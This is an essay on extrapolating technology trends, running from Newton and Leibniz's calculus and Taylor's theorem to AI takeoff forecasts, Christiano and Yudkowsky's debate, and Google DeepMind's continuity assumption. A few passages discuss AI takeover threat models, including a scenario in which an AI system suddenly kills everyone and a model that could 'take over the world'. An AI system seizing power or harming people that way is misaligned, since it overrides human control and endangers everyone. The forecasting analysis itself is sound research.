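# Discontinuities in Technological Change and the Limits of Extending Recent Trends, from the Calculus of Newton and Leibniz to AI Forecasting

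## What a local trend is, and what counts as a break

A local linear trend is the straight line that best fits a quantity over a short recent period. Technology forecasters choose a metric to represent progress, such as top speed, cost or a test score, and fit a line to a few years of data. They then extrapolate, which means extending the line past the last data point. Governments, companies and researchers make decisions based on these extrapolations.

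A recent case from AI shows the difficulty of choosing which trend to extend. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks their time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a system completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, with signs of a faster pace towards the end. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report whose text language models largely drafted and researchers checked, considers both paces. If the seven-month doubling held, AI agents would manage week-long projects by the late 2020s. If the recent acceleration persisted, they might do so by late 2026 or early 2027, which would already be too soon for a ministry that needs two years to write rules for such agents. Extrapolation could not show which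 pace would continue because, according to the report, it assumes continuity and cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus.

### The derivative and the tangent

Calculus, which Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz made into a general method in the late seventeenth century, explains why a straight line fits so well near the present. It starts with the problem of how fast something is changing at a single instant. Average speed is distance divided by time. The speed at an instant is the value these averages approach as the time interval gets shorter, and this value is called the derivative.

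Suppose a quantity equals t² at time t. Between t = 1 and t = 1 + h it rises by (1 + h)² − 1, which is 2h + h². Dividing by h gives an average rate of 2 + h. As h shrinks towards zero, this rate approaches 2, which is the derivative at t = 1. The tangent there is the straight line through the point (1, 1) with slope 2.

The leftover h² is the part of the curve that the tangent misses, and it shrinks much faster than h does. Over an interval of 0.1 the curve rises by 0.21 and the tangent by 0.20, a gap of about 5% of the rise. Over an interval of 0.01 the figures are 0.0201 and 0.0200, and the gap is about 0.5%. Anyone who zooms in far enough on a point where a curve has a derivative will see something that looks straight. (A corner stays a corner at every magnification, and a gap stays a gap.)

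Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, gives the example of Halley's Comet, whose speed changes constantly as the sun's pull on it changes. A computer can trace the comet's path by moving it in a straight line for a nanosecond, updating its velocity, and repeating. Calculus takes this to the limit of infinitely many, infinitely small steps. The steps add up to the right orbit only because the law of gravity determines each update. A technology forecaster usually knows the current trend but has no law for calculating how it will change. Calculus can bound the gap between a curve and its tangent only if the forecaster already knows how sharply the curve can bend. Classical calculus also doesn't account for noise, so a line fitted to real data is at most an estimate of a tangent.

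### Scales and shapes of growth

On an ordinary scale, equal distances stand for equal differences, so the step from 10 to 20 is as long as the step from 90 to 100. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. A forecaster who extends a straight line therefore predicts the same gain every year on an ordinary scale, but the same percentage gain every year on a logarithmic scale.

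The four invented examples below all start at 100 and are rising by 10 a year at year 0, so they have the same tangent there. The growth rate in each table is the yearly rate of change at that moment, as a percentage of the level.

Linear growth adds a constant amount per period. Its percentage rate falls as the level rises, so it bends downwards on a logarithmic scale.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 20 |
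|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 100 | 110 | 120 | 150 | 190 | 300 |
| Growth rate | 10% | 9.1% | 8.3% | 6.7% | 5.3% | 3.3% |

A quantity that grows exponentially increases at a constant percentage rate and plots as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. It becomes very large but never reaches infinity.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 100 | 111 | 122 | 165 | 246 | 739 |
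| Growth rate | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises over time, so the line curves upwards even on a logarithmic scale. The formula reaches infinity at a finite date, which here is year 10.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 100 | 111 | 125 | 200 | 1,000 | infinite |
| Growth rate | 10% | 11% | 12.5% | 20% | 100% | – |

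An S-curve starts out nearly exponential and flattens as it nears a ceiling. The standard form is the logistic curve. This one has a ceiling of 500, and its yearly gains are largest around year 11, when it passes 250.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 100 | 110 | 122 | 159 | 218 | 376 | 487 |
| Growth rate | 10% | 9.7% | 9.5% | 8.5% | 7.1% | 3.1% | 0.3% |

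After one year the four levels differ by about 1%, which ordinary measurement error would hide. By year 9 the highest is more than five times the lowest.

The equations behind the curves are nearly as hard to tell apart. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, compares three of them for a population N. Exponential growth follows dN/dt = N/T, where dN/dt is the rate at which N grows and T is a constant. Subtracting a term proportional to N² from the right-hand side gives the logistic curve, which levels off. Adding that term instead gives a curve that runs to infinity at a finite date. While N is small, the N² term is too small to measure and all three solutions look exponential, even though the sign of that term determines whether growth later levels off or runs to infinity.

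Yakovenko also identifies hyperbolas by plotting 1/N. In the hyperbolic table above, 1/N at years 0, 1, 2 and 5 is 0.010, 0.009, 0.008 and 0.005, a straight line that reaches zero at year 10. The reciprocal of world population followed such a line for a long time. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to nearly two thousand years of population estimates and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, and the margin of error was five and a half years either way, as a mathematical biologist told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The day has passed, with world population at about eight billion. The growth rate had peaked in 1968, eight years after the forecast.

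### Three meanings of "discontinuous"

In mathematics, a curve is continuous where it has no gap. We cannot use that definition to decide whether technological progress was discontinuous, because the data are separate points and a smooth curve can pass through any finite set of them. Writers on technology use "discontinuous" more loosely to mean a departure from what people expected, and they apply the word to three different things.

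One kind of break is a jump in level, in which a single advance lands far above the level the earlier trend implied. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, gives nuclear weapons as an example of a jump in explosive power and contrasts them with the steadier improvement of computer processors. Researchers express the size of a jump in years of earlier progress. If a metric has been gaining 10 points a year and one invention adds 50 at once, the discontinuity is five years. Growth may then return to its old pace.

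In a change of rate, progress continues from the same level but at a clearly different speed, so the graph has a corner rather than a gap. Yakovenko finds one in world population around 1693, which he attributes to the onset of the Industrial Revolution and the shift to fossil fuels. The population was about 0.58 billion both just before and just after the change, but the speed of growth roughly quadrupled. If the earlier curve had continued, the world would now have about 0.8 billion people, a tenth of the actual number. A change of rate is harder to notice than a jump because the first few readings after the corner are still close to the old line. "Break" here means either a jump or a change of rate.

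The remaining use of the word covers growth that follows one smooth formula but moves faster than people can respond. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous but too steep to ski down safely. The essay discusses researcher Tom Davidson's model of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Davidson predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, with significantly superhuman systems within a year after that. Such a path need not contain a jump or a corner, but AI would still advance faster than most legislatures could respond.

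Paul Christiano, a leading defender of the view that takeoff will be gradual, has a test that illustrates the same point. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expects world output to complete a doubling over four years before the first one-year doubling. Even in this slow scenario, output grows by about 19% a year during the four-year doubling.

CeSIA therefore treats speed and continuity as separate properties and describes continuity as a measure of surprise. It also concedes that people often use "fast takeoff" and "discontinuous takeoff" interchangeably. The same confusion appears at the companies building the systems. In early 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* said the company no longer saw artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can) as a discontinuous moment, but as one point in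 a series of increasingly useful systems. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, from a research institute that has long warned of sudden takeoff, asked what "continuous" meant and called the message about pace confusing. The question was fair, because a series of increasingly useful systems rules out one enormous jump but is compatible with a sharp change of rate, and with progress too fast for anyone to react to.

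### One curve, seen at different scales

World output over the past twelve thousand years is a good test of these meanings because people describe it both as a smooth climb and as a series of revolutions. The estimates Roodman assembled run from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (four million people at a subsistence income of $400 a year, in 1990 dollars) to about $74 trillion in 2019. The early figures are rough guesses.

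On ordinary scales, the series is flat for almost its whole length and then nearly vertical. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, so on a chart thirty centimetres wide, the curve climbs the entire upper half of the page in the half millimetre that covers those nineteen years. But people living through them saw average growth of under 4% a year.

The curve still bends upward when output is plotted on a logarithmic scale, so growth was faster than exponential. Roodman then put time on a logarithmic scale too, measured in years before 2047, the median year in which output reaches infinity across runs of his fitted model. The points then fall close to a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions shrink to what he calls "gentle ripples". Seen this way, the past is a single hyperbola-like curve that has been steepening since before the invention of writing, with no real break.

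Roodman built a version of the model that includes random shocks, fitted it only to the data up to 1700, and simulated growth to 1820 many times. Actual output in 1820, $741 billion, was at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths. He repeated the exercise for later dates, each time fitting the model to all the earlier data, and output was again above the 90th percentile in 1870 and in 1913. He concluded from these three consecutive results that nineteenth-century growth did break with the past, even compared with a model in which growth accelerates. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

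A claim that something was or was not a break is incomplete without the earlier trend and the time scale. Most of economic history departs from a steady exponential trend. Roodman's accelerating curve accommodates the agricultural revolution, but it underestimates nineteenth-century growth and overestimates growth since 1990. Someone watching output year by year would have found few dates when they could say that anything had changed.

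### Why the distinction matters for AI

How much warning people get depends on how smooth and how steep the curve is. If AI speeds up AI research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, outsiders can watch the earlier stages and prepare for the later ones. Sarma and colleagues contrast this with a feedback loop that compresses years of progress into months or weeks, possibly inside a laboratory before its products change, where outsiders would see little of it.

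Jumps in capability affect whether developers and governments can try out safety measures on weaker systems first. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's strategy in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. One of their assumptions is continuity, meaning that general capability makes no large jumps as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. This lets them test a method on today's models, find the flaws, and plan only for the next few steps in scale. If AI went in a single step from chatbots to systems that made all human work obsolete, they write, some major unforeseen problem would be very likely.

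Their assumption measures progress against inputs, so it sets no limit on progress per calendar year. If AI systems take over much of the research, those inputs could grow very quickly, and several steps that each satisfy the assumption might happen within a few months. Each system would still resemble the one before it closely enough for tests to carry over, but there might not be time to run them. The authors recognize this and suggest that AI may have to do part of the safety work.

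Beliefs about whether AI progress is continuous can shift the burden of proof in decisions about releasing models. OpenAI argues in its statement that in a discontinuous world, safety lessons come from treating current systems with far more caution than their power seems to warrant, as the company did when it at first withheld its GPT-2 language model. In a continuous world, it argues, the way to make the next system safe is to release the current one and learn from it. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the statement tilted the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, as Fortune (2025) reported.

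The pace of progress can also affect the balance of power. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival. Its score on some capability metric is 1.4 times the rival's if capability doubles every year, and 64 times the rival's if it doubles every month. This larger lead doesn't require a jump, though a breakthrough that only one group had could have a similar effect. It is unclear how far a higher score would translate into commercial or military power, but CeSIA also expects a fast takeoff to favour a single leader, since others would have less time to catch up.

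AI forecasters hold three broad positions on where the current trend leads. Those who expect continuity think capabilities will keep improving without large jumps, possibly much faster than today, because a slightly weaker system will precede each powerful one. Those who expect a break think that past some threshold, most often the point at which AI can do most AI research, capabilities will leap or suddenly start growing faster. Those who expect levelling off think that diminishing returns, or shortages of data, hardware or new ideas, will flatten the curve, perhaps after years of growth that looked exponential.

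## How far calculus lets a recent trend be extended

Forecasters who disagree about where AI is heading can all draw the same tangent through the last few years of data. Calculus limits how far the true curve can stray from that tangent, but calculating that distance requires knowing how fast, at most, the curve's slope will change over the forecast period.

### The error of a tangent

Write f(t) for the level of some quantity at time t. At the present moment a, the tangent has slope f′(a), so a forecaster who follows it for a further time h predicts f(a) + f′(a)h. The second derivative, f″, is the rate at which the slope itself changes. It is zero along a straight line and large where a curve bends sharply. Taylor's theorem, which goes back to a version that the English mathematician Brook Taylor published in 1715, gives the exact size of the tangent's error for any curve that has a second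 derivative all along the way:

f(a + h) = f(a) + f′(a)h + f″(c)h²/2

Here c is some moment between a and a + h. The theorem does not specify which one, so a forecaster has to allow for the worst case. If M is the largest absolute value of f″ between a and a + h, the tangent's error is at most M·h²/2.

M describes the period between now and the forecast date, which nobody has observed, but people sometimes know it anyway. For example, a car might be travelling at 20 metres per second, with tyres that grip well enough to change that speed by at most 8 metres per second each second. Half a second from now, it will be 10 metres further on, give or take 1 metre. After five seconds, the estimate is 100 metres, give or take 100. The figure of 8 comes from the physics of tyres, and if the driver had been cruising at a steady speed, no record of the car's past positions would reveal it.

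The table follows a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every seven months, the pace METR reported for the time horizon of AI systems. It compares the tangent at the start with the true value. It also shows the error a forecaster would expect if the second derivative stayed at its starting value, and the error bound from Taylor's theorem.

| Months ahead | True value | Tangent | Actual error | Error expected from today's bend | Taylor's bound |
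|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 1.69 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 28 | 16 | 3.77 | 12.2 | 3.8 | 61.5 |
| 42 | 64 | 5.16 | 58.8 | 8.6 | 553 |

The tangent line gives a passable estimate at seven months but a useless one at 42. Estimating its error from the curve's bend today gives too small a figure every time, because the curve bends more sharply as it climbs. The error bound is large enough to be safe, but it is far larger than the actual error. Calculating it also required knowing that the quantity would keep doubling, which is what is in question.

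Adding the bend to the forecast gives 7.6 at 28 months, still less than half the true value. The bend is also hard to measure. Three monthly readings around the start would be 0.906, 1 and 1.104. The increases are 0.094 and 0.104, and the bend is the difference between them, about 0.01. If the middle reading were 1% too high, at 1.01, the increases would be 0.104 and 0.094, and the curve would seem to bend downwards.

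### Straight lines on a logarithmic scale

Steady doubling plots as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so extending that line removes the tangent's error in this example and gives exactly 16 at 28 months and 64 at 42. But the forecaster is now assuming that the doubling time will stay the same.

Suppose the doubling time halves at the start, to three and a half months. The quantity then doubles eight times in 28 months and reaches 256 times its starting value, while the line still gives 16 times. An AI system that begins with a time horizon of one hour would reach more than six working weeks, compared with two working days on the line. Taylor's bound does not apply, because the curve has a corner at the start and so no second derivative there.

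A gradual change can also cause a large error. If the pace rises steadily from one doubling per seven months to one per three and a half over the full 28 months, the quantity doubles six times and reaches 64. The bound does apply in this case, and it correctly gives an error of exactly two doublings. But after one month the quantity is only 0.2% above the old line, a difference few measurements of technology could detect.

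In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) argued that most long-range forecasters mistake exponential change for linear change, because they judge its pace mainly from recent experience and an exponential looks straight over a short period. Even sophisticated commentators, he said, therefore extend the current pace for 10 or 100 years, which he called the "intuitive linear" view. A Nobel laureate on a panel had said that self-replicating nanoscale machines were a hundred years away. Kurzweil thought this was a fair estimate at the current pace, but he believed that the pace was doubling every decade and that a century's worth of progress would take only 25 years.

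His figure of 25 years is right if each period's progress is calculated at the pace reached by the end of that decade, which gives 20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second and 40 in the next five years. If the pace rises continuously, the answer is about 30 years. Either way, the laureate's straight-line forecast is too slow by a factor of three or four.

Kurzweil also explained why exponential growth seems to come out of nowhere. In the 1980s the internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years, and the public did not notice. A decade later it quadrupled again in two years, from 20 million to 80 million.

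Kurzweil's geometry is right, but a short piece of many other curves also looks like an exponential, because it is nearly straight on a logarithmic scale. He found an example himself when he plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The points curved upwards even on a logarithmic scale, because speed per $1,000 doubled every three years before 1950 but every year by 2001. Someone who fitted an exponential in 1940 would have made the same kind of mistake as the laureate. Kurzweil's case for continued acceleration therefore depends on a separate causal claim, that people use each generation of technology to build the next.

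### Exponential or S-curve?

The error can also run the other way. Let E be an exponential and K a ceiling, and let N be the logistic curve that starts out along E and levels off at K. At every moment

N = E/(1 + E/K)

Rearranging the formula gives (E − N)/E = N/K, so the percentage by which the logistic curve falls below its matching exponential equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. The shortfall is 1% when the curve is at 1% of its ceiling, 10% at 10% and 50% at 50%.

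This leaves little time between the first clear sign of a ceiling and the slowdown itself. With an early doubling time of seven months, the shortfall takes two years to grow from 1% to 10%. After another 22 months, the curve is at half its ceiling and its yearly gains have begun to shrink. In practice the sign is even harder to see, because nobody has the matching exponential to compare with, and an exponential fitted to recent data will absorb part of the shortfall as a slightly lower growth rate.

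Early readings contain even less information about the height of the ceiling. If two S-curves follow the same exponential at first but have ceilings of 1,000 and 10,000, their values are 9.90 and 9.99 when the exponential reaches 10.

Epidemics posed the same problem in the spring of 2020. *Logistic equation and COVID-19* (2020) applies the logistic curve to countries where the first wave was nearly over. Early case counts are enough to estimate the growth rate, and early counts that don't look exponential can rule out a logistic curve. But nobody can estimate where the curve will level off until growth has slowed from exponential. The logistic model did not suit South Korea's data at all.

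Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, went further and argued that nobody can calculate with certainty when an epidemic will stop growing until it has done so. They found the same difficulty in error-free artificial data, and larger data sets did not necessarily help. They attributed this to exponential growth itself. An epidemic is easier to forecast than a technology in one respect, because everyone knows that the finite number of people limits its growth. Forecasters may disagree about whether a technology has any ceiling within reach.

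### A smooth curve that gives no warning

An S-curve shows a faint early sign of its future, but some curves show none. One example is the function f(t) = 0 for t ≤ 0 and f(t) = e^(−1/t) for t > 0, where e is about 2.718.

| t | −1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(t) | 0 | 0 | 0.000000002 | 0.000045 | 0.0067 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.82 |

This curve has no gaps or corners, and it can be differentiated any number of times at every point. Yet at t = 0 all of its derivatives are zero. To the right of 0, each derivative equals e^(−1/t) multiplied by a polynomial in 1/t. As t approaches 0, the polynomial may become very large, but e^(−1/t) shrinks faster than any power of t, so the product still goes to zero.

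A forecaster at t = 0 who had a perfect record of the past and the exact value of every derivative would still use Taylor's formula to predict that nothing will ever change. Adding terms for the third derivative, the fourth and so on doesn't help, because here each extra term is zero. Taylor's theorem still holds, because M has to be at least as large as the second derivative's peak, about 2.5 at t = 0.21, but the forecaster can't detect that peak from anything before t = 0.

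The example is artificial as a picture of technology, but chemists use much the same formula to describe how the speed of a reaction depends on temperature. In their version, the Arrhenius equation, absolute temperature replaces t.

Exponential and logistic curves are analytic, which means that near every point, Taylor's formula with infinitely many terms reproduces the curve exactly. If a forecaster knew that a curve was analytic, perfect knowledge of any short piece would determine the rest. But this would require measurements with no error, and the monthly readings above show how much harm an error of 1% can do. Also, nothing in calculus implies that technological progress follows an analytic curve.

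### Leibniz's law of continuity

A forecaster could try to fill the gap with a general principle about how the world changes. Leibniz proposed one in 1687, which appears in English in *The Shorter Leibniz Texts*. He held that if two cases approach each other until the difference between them vanishes, their outcomes must approach each other too. Grant (1994), in *Leibniz and the Spell of the Continuous*, reads this as very nearly the modern definition of a continuous function, which mathematicians did not state rigorously until 1817.

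Leibniz used the principle to find mistakes in physics. René Descartes had claimed that when two equal bodies collide head-on at equal speeds, both rebound, but that if one is even slightly larger, it keeps going and only the smaller one rebounds. An immeasurably small difference in size would then determine whether the larger body reversed direction. Leibniz correctly concluded that the rules must be wrong.

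Leibniz later applied the idea of continuity to change over time. His *New Essays on Human Understanding* (English version, 2005) contains the maxim that "nature never makes leaps", which he called the Law of Continuity. Under this law, a body cannot go from rest to six miles an hour without passing through three. The law rules out jumps in a quantity and, when applied to the quantity's rate of change as in this example, also rules out corners in its graph.

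Calculus gives the consequences of a curve being smooth, but it cannot prove that a real quantity follows a smooth curve. Leibniz called the law of continuity "absolutely necessary in geometry" but thought it held in physics because God's wisdom "acts as a perfect geometrician". In a letter of 1703 he added that the law was "not altogether of geometric necessity". Grant connects Leibniz's confidence in it with the well-behaved curves that mathematicians of his day studied. They had not yet encountered continuous curves that have no tangent anywhere. The law also led Leibniz to reject atoms, since separate particles in empty space would break the continuity of matter, but later science contradicted him on this.

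Even if the law were true without exception, it would be of little use for forecasting, because it doesn't limit how fast change can happen. Leibniz gave the example of a spark that falls into a great store of gunpowder and destroys a city. He did not count this as a leap, because the same general principles explain each stage of the explosion. He thought a tiny change could have a huge effect in composite things, though not in simple ones. Most technologies are composite, and so are the economies that produce them.

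### Why astronomers could extend the path of a comet

Leibniz did not think a long run of similar observations was enough to establish a rule. He wrote in the *New Essays* that the Greeks and Romans had always seen day turn into night within twenty-four hours, but would have been wrong to expect the same near the North Pole. A regularity can fail when the factors behind it change, so the wisest people look for its reason so that they know when to expect exceptions.

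Leibniz pressed the point in letters to the Swiss mathematician Jakob Bernoulli, collected in their *Correspondence Regarding the Art of Conjecturing*. Bernoulli had proved that the results of repeated trials settle close to the true odds if there are enough trials. In December 1703 Leibniz objected that new diseases keep appearing, so no number of past deaths can determine how people will die in future. He then made a similar argument about the paths of comets. A regular curve can be drawn through any set of observed positions. If we add a point off that curve, between two of the observations, we can draw another regular curve through the old points and the new one. Both curves fit every observation. Since the extra point could go in infinitely many places, infinitely many curves fit.

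Bernoulli accepted much of this in his reply of April 1704. He agreed that people must make new observations if diseases multiply over time. He defended the value of data by pointing out that five positions along a parabola are better evidence for a parabola than four, because the fifth rules out infinitely many other curves. But he admitted that the conclusion would be "quite flimsy and uncertain" unless the true path was a simple curve. He assumed that it was, because he believed nature everywhere follows the simplest paths.

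Isaac Newton had already found a way to draw one curve through any set of points. Dennis and Addington (2009), in *Newton and Empirical Interpolation*, quote a letter of 1676 in which he called this "one of the prettiest problems that I can ever hope to solve". When the readings are equally spaced, the method starts with repeated subtraction. Take five readings of the doubling quantity, seven months apart:

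- The readings are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16.
- The differences between neighbouring readings are 1, 2, 4 and 8.
- The differences between those are 1, 2 and 4.
- Subtracting again gives 1 and 2, and once more gives a single 1.

Newton's curve is the polynomial for which that last difference stays the same for ever. If x counts seven-month steps from the first reading, it is

y = 1 + x + x(x−1)/2 + x(x−1)(x−2)/6 + x(x−1)(x−2)(x−3)/24

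The formula is very accurate for interpolation, which means estimating a value between known points. Halfway between the third and fourth readings, it gives 5.65, and the true value is 5.66. It is less accurate outside the data. One step past the last reading, it gives 31 instead of 32, and four steps past, it gives 163 instead of 256. The formula resembles Taylor's because Taylor, as Dennis and Addington note, worked from difference tables like this one.

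In *Philosophiae Naturalis Principia Mathematica*, Newton used the method to estimate a comet's position at a time between sightings. Three or four sightings were enough if the differences in position were only four or five degrees, and he recommended five if they were ten or twenty. To predict where the comet would go next, he relied on his theory of gravity rather than the polynomial. He had shown from that theory that comets move along conic sections (ellipses, parabolas and hyperbolas) with the sun at a focus. Given that law, three observations were enough to determine the whole path of a comet moving in a parabola. If he had no sighting at a convenient time for this calculation, he used the polynomial to estimate the comet's position then.

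The law made very long extrapolations possible. In 1758 Alexis Clairaut, Joseph Lalande and Nicole-Reine Lepaute calculated when Halley's Comet, last seen in 1682, would next pass closest to the sun. History Today's *Calculating the Return of Halley’s Comet* describes how they worked out the relative positions of the sun, the comet and Jupiter throughout the comet's orbit, because Jupiter's pull affects the timing. They predicted mid-April 1759, give or take a month, and the comet arrived in mid-March, an error of one month after 76 years. A polynomial fitted to the 1682 sightings would have stopped giving useful predictions long before 1759.

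Bernoulli assumed a simple curve and Newton derived one from a law, but neither got the shape of the path from the observations alone. A technology forecaster also needs a reason from outside the data, but has nothing as dependable as gravity. An equation for how progress feeds back on itself could serve a similar purpose, if someone could show that it was the right equation. Past errors in extending trends for other technologies give a statistical margin of error, assuming the new case resembles the old ones. More modest reasons can justify shorter extensions. For example, a chip maker that is already building its next two factories has good reason, separate from the trend itself, to extend its output trend until they open.

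## The case that progress will stay continuous

The main reason to expect AI to improve without large jumps is economic. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano argued that many groups would try to build a system able to transform the world economy, because it would be so valuable. A slightly worse system would be easier to build and almost as valuable, so someone would build that one first. The economy would then already be changing quickly when the better system appeared.

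Christiano also put the point in terms of investment. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI system that could take over the world. Six months earlier, someone would almost certainly have found it worthwhile to raise half as much and train a system that could transform the world but not take it over, because they would have earned extraordinary profits during those six months. The same reasoning applies to the system before that one, and so on back to products that companies already sell.

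Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI who expects a sudden takeoff, answered Christiano's essay passage by passage in September 2021, and the two then argued about it in an online chat. Yudkowsky's main complaint was that a design with 95% of the necessary technology often has less than 10% of the impact. He said nobody had released a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. He gave the most weight to the gap between chimpanzees and humans.

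Christiano replied that his claim was about what successive systems could do, and that he had no strong view about how much technology they would share. He argued that if some AI could improve itself to a vastly superhuman level in a day, then a system from years earlier could have done it in a month, and that earlier system would have taken off first.

### The doubling test

Christiano turns this view into a forecast of a gradual takeoff, which he defines as world output completing a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he still gives about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff, which would make the forecast wrong.

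At the 3–4% annual growth of recent years, output doubles only about every twenty years, so even the four-year doubling would be a sharp acceleration. The hyperbola tabulated in the first section passes the test because it doubles from 125 to 250 between years 2 and 6, before its first one-year doubling, from 500 to 1,000, between years 8 and 9. A path that reaches infinity within a decade can therefore count as a "slow" takeoff. The path Yudkowsky considered most likely does not pass, because growth stays at about 5% a year until an AI system suddenly kills everyone.

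World output is an indirect measure of what AI can do. Yudkowsky expected regulation to hold output back, since scientists can already design a vaccine in a day but need years to get permission to sell it. Christiano thought the whole world was unlikely to refuse to build more factories, robots, solar panels and computer chips. He conceded that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people were unable or unwilling to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day became willing.

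The forecast could also fail without any break in capability. Tom Davidson's model of takeoff is continuous, but in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* he gives a 25% chance, assuming AGI arrives by 2100, that AI will take less than a year to go from being able to do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them. A takeoff that quick would leave little time for a four-year doubling.

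### Why effort smooths a curve

Competition gives people a reason to build the intermediate systems, but it doesn't guarantee that the steps between them will be small. The argument for small steps relies on the size of the field.

Suppose each research project has a 10% chance every year of a breakthrough worth 10 points, and otherwise contributes nothing. Each project then adds an average of one point a year. A field with a single project will typically go years without progress, then gain ten years' worth at once. A field with 10,000 independent projects will have about 1,000 breakthroughs every year, so its total will rise almost in a straight line.

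The table shows how much the yearly gain typically varies (its standard deviation), as a percentage of the average gain. In the last column, any two projects have a correlation of 0.01, so their successes coincide very slightly more often than they would by chance.

| Projects | Variation if independent | Variation if slightly correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300% | 300% |
| 100 | 30% | 42% |
| 10,000 | 3% | 30% |

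With that slight correlation, the variation never falls below 30%, however many projects join. A new chip or training method that helps all the projects at once would create such a correlation, so the smoothing depends heavily on advances being at least partly independent.

The case for continuity also depends on no single idea being worth far more than all the rest. The researcher Carl Shulman discussed this in a later conversation with Christiano, Yudkowsky and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. He thought the history of technology, including computer science, showed that valuable ideas are spread widely enough for the law of large numbers to work as a first approximation when thousands or millions of people contribute. He expected wild acceleration once AI began to improve AI, but thought an unprecedented leap in algorithms was unlikely to coincide with it.

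When many teams work in a field, they also use up its easy gains. Christiano expected individual AI projects to leap ahead all the time, for example when a team learns of a standard technique it had missed. The leading projects already use the standard techniques, so they have fewer large gains left to find.

### Google DeepMind's version

Shah and colleagues argue in their 2025 safety strategy for Google DeepMind that when thousands of researchers spend billions of dollars a year on one goal, the work divides into many subproblems, and a leap on one of them often doesn't cause a leap in overall progress.

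Some subproblems are complements, so a system must solve all of them. For example, an AI agent that makes a sound plan for half of its tasks and carries out half of those plans completes a quarter of its tasks. Perfect planning would raise that only to half, because the agent would still fail to carry out half of its plans. Other subproblems are substitutes, so progress on one can make up for a lack of progress on another. Better training data and a better algorithm, for instance, might each make a model more accurate. For substitutes, total progress is a sum of partly independent contributions, as in the table above.

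Complements can also produce a jump if only one piece is missing. An agent that plans perfectly but can't carry out any plan completes no tasks. If it suddenly learned to carry out every plan, its completion rate would go from 0% to 100%. Shah and colleagues find threshold effects the most convincing argument against their position. They discuss chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step. The technique helps only models above a certain size. But performance with it improves smoothly as models grow, and that size is where it overtakes ordinary prompting. Shah and colleagues expect thresholds to have a minimal effect, since other technologies have them too and large jumps are still rare.

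They also cite measurements of how predictable AI models' performance is. In one study, researchers predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of that model's computing power. In another, forecasts of scores on broad benchmarks across a tenfold increase in computing power were wrong by up to 20 percentage points. The second result is weaker support for continuity, because a substantial jump could fall within an error that large.

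DeepMind's strategy can work despite some surprises, as long as no model goes from incapable to reliable at a task in one step. The surprises must also be rare enough for developers to handle with reasonable effort, and each must be limited to a narrow set of skills. A model that suddenly excels at one skill will probably still lack others it needs for a complex real-world task.

All this assumes that AI developers stay within the current paradigm, in which they scale up computing power and data, train systems through learning and search, and find more efficient algorithms. A large enough paradigm shift could create new subproblems and change the rate of progress, and Shah and colleagues say they would then have to fundamentally reconsider their approach. Even within the paradigm, a radically different training method could start well above the old trend. They consider this unlikely but don't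 rule it out.

They doubt that a rival paradigm will displace the current one soon, partly because the current one has most of the expertise and money and its success discourages investment in alternatives. This concentration makes a shift less likely but also weakens the case that any shift would be smooth. If few people are working on the alternative that succeeds, there will be little averaging to smooth its progress.

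### Gradual progress can be fast

Christiano's "slow" takeoff brings large changes earlier than a sudden takeoff would. In a fast takeoff, he wrote, growth might go from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. In his scenario the world passes through 30%, so it is in upheaval before the most powerful systems exist. In 2021 he thought it very likely that the world economy would grow by 10% in some year before any AI catastrophe. He also expected annual spending on AI research and development to rise from around $10 billion to perhaps trillions. Yudkowsky expected output to stay close to its trend until the catastrophe.

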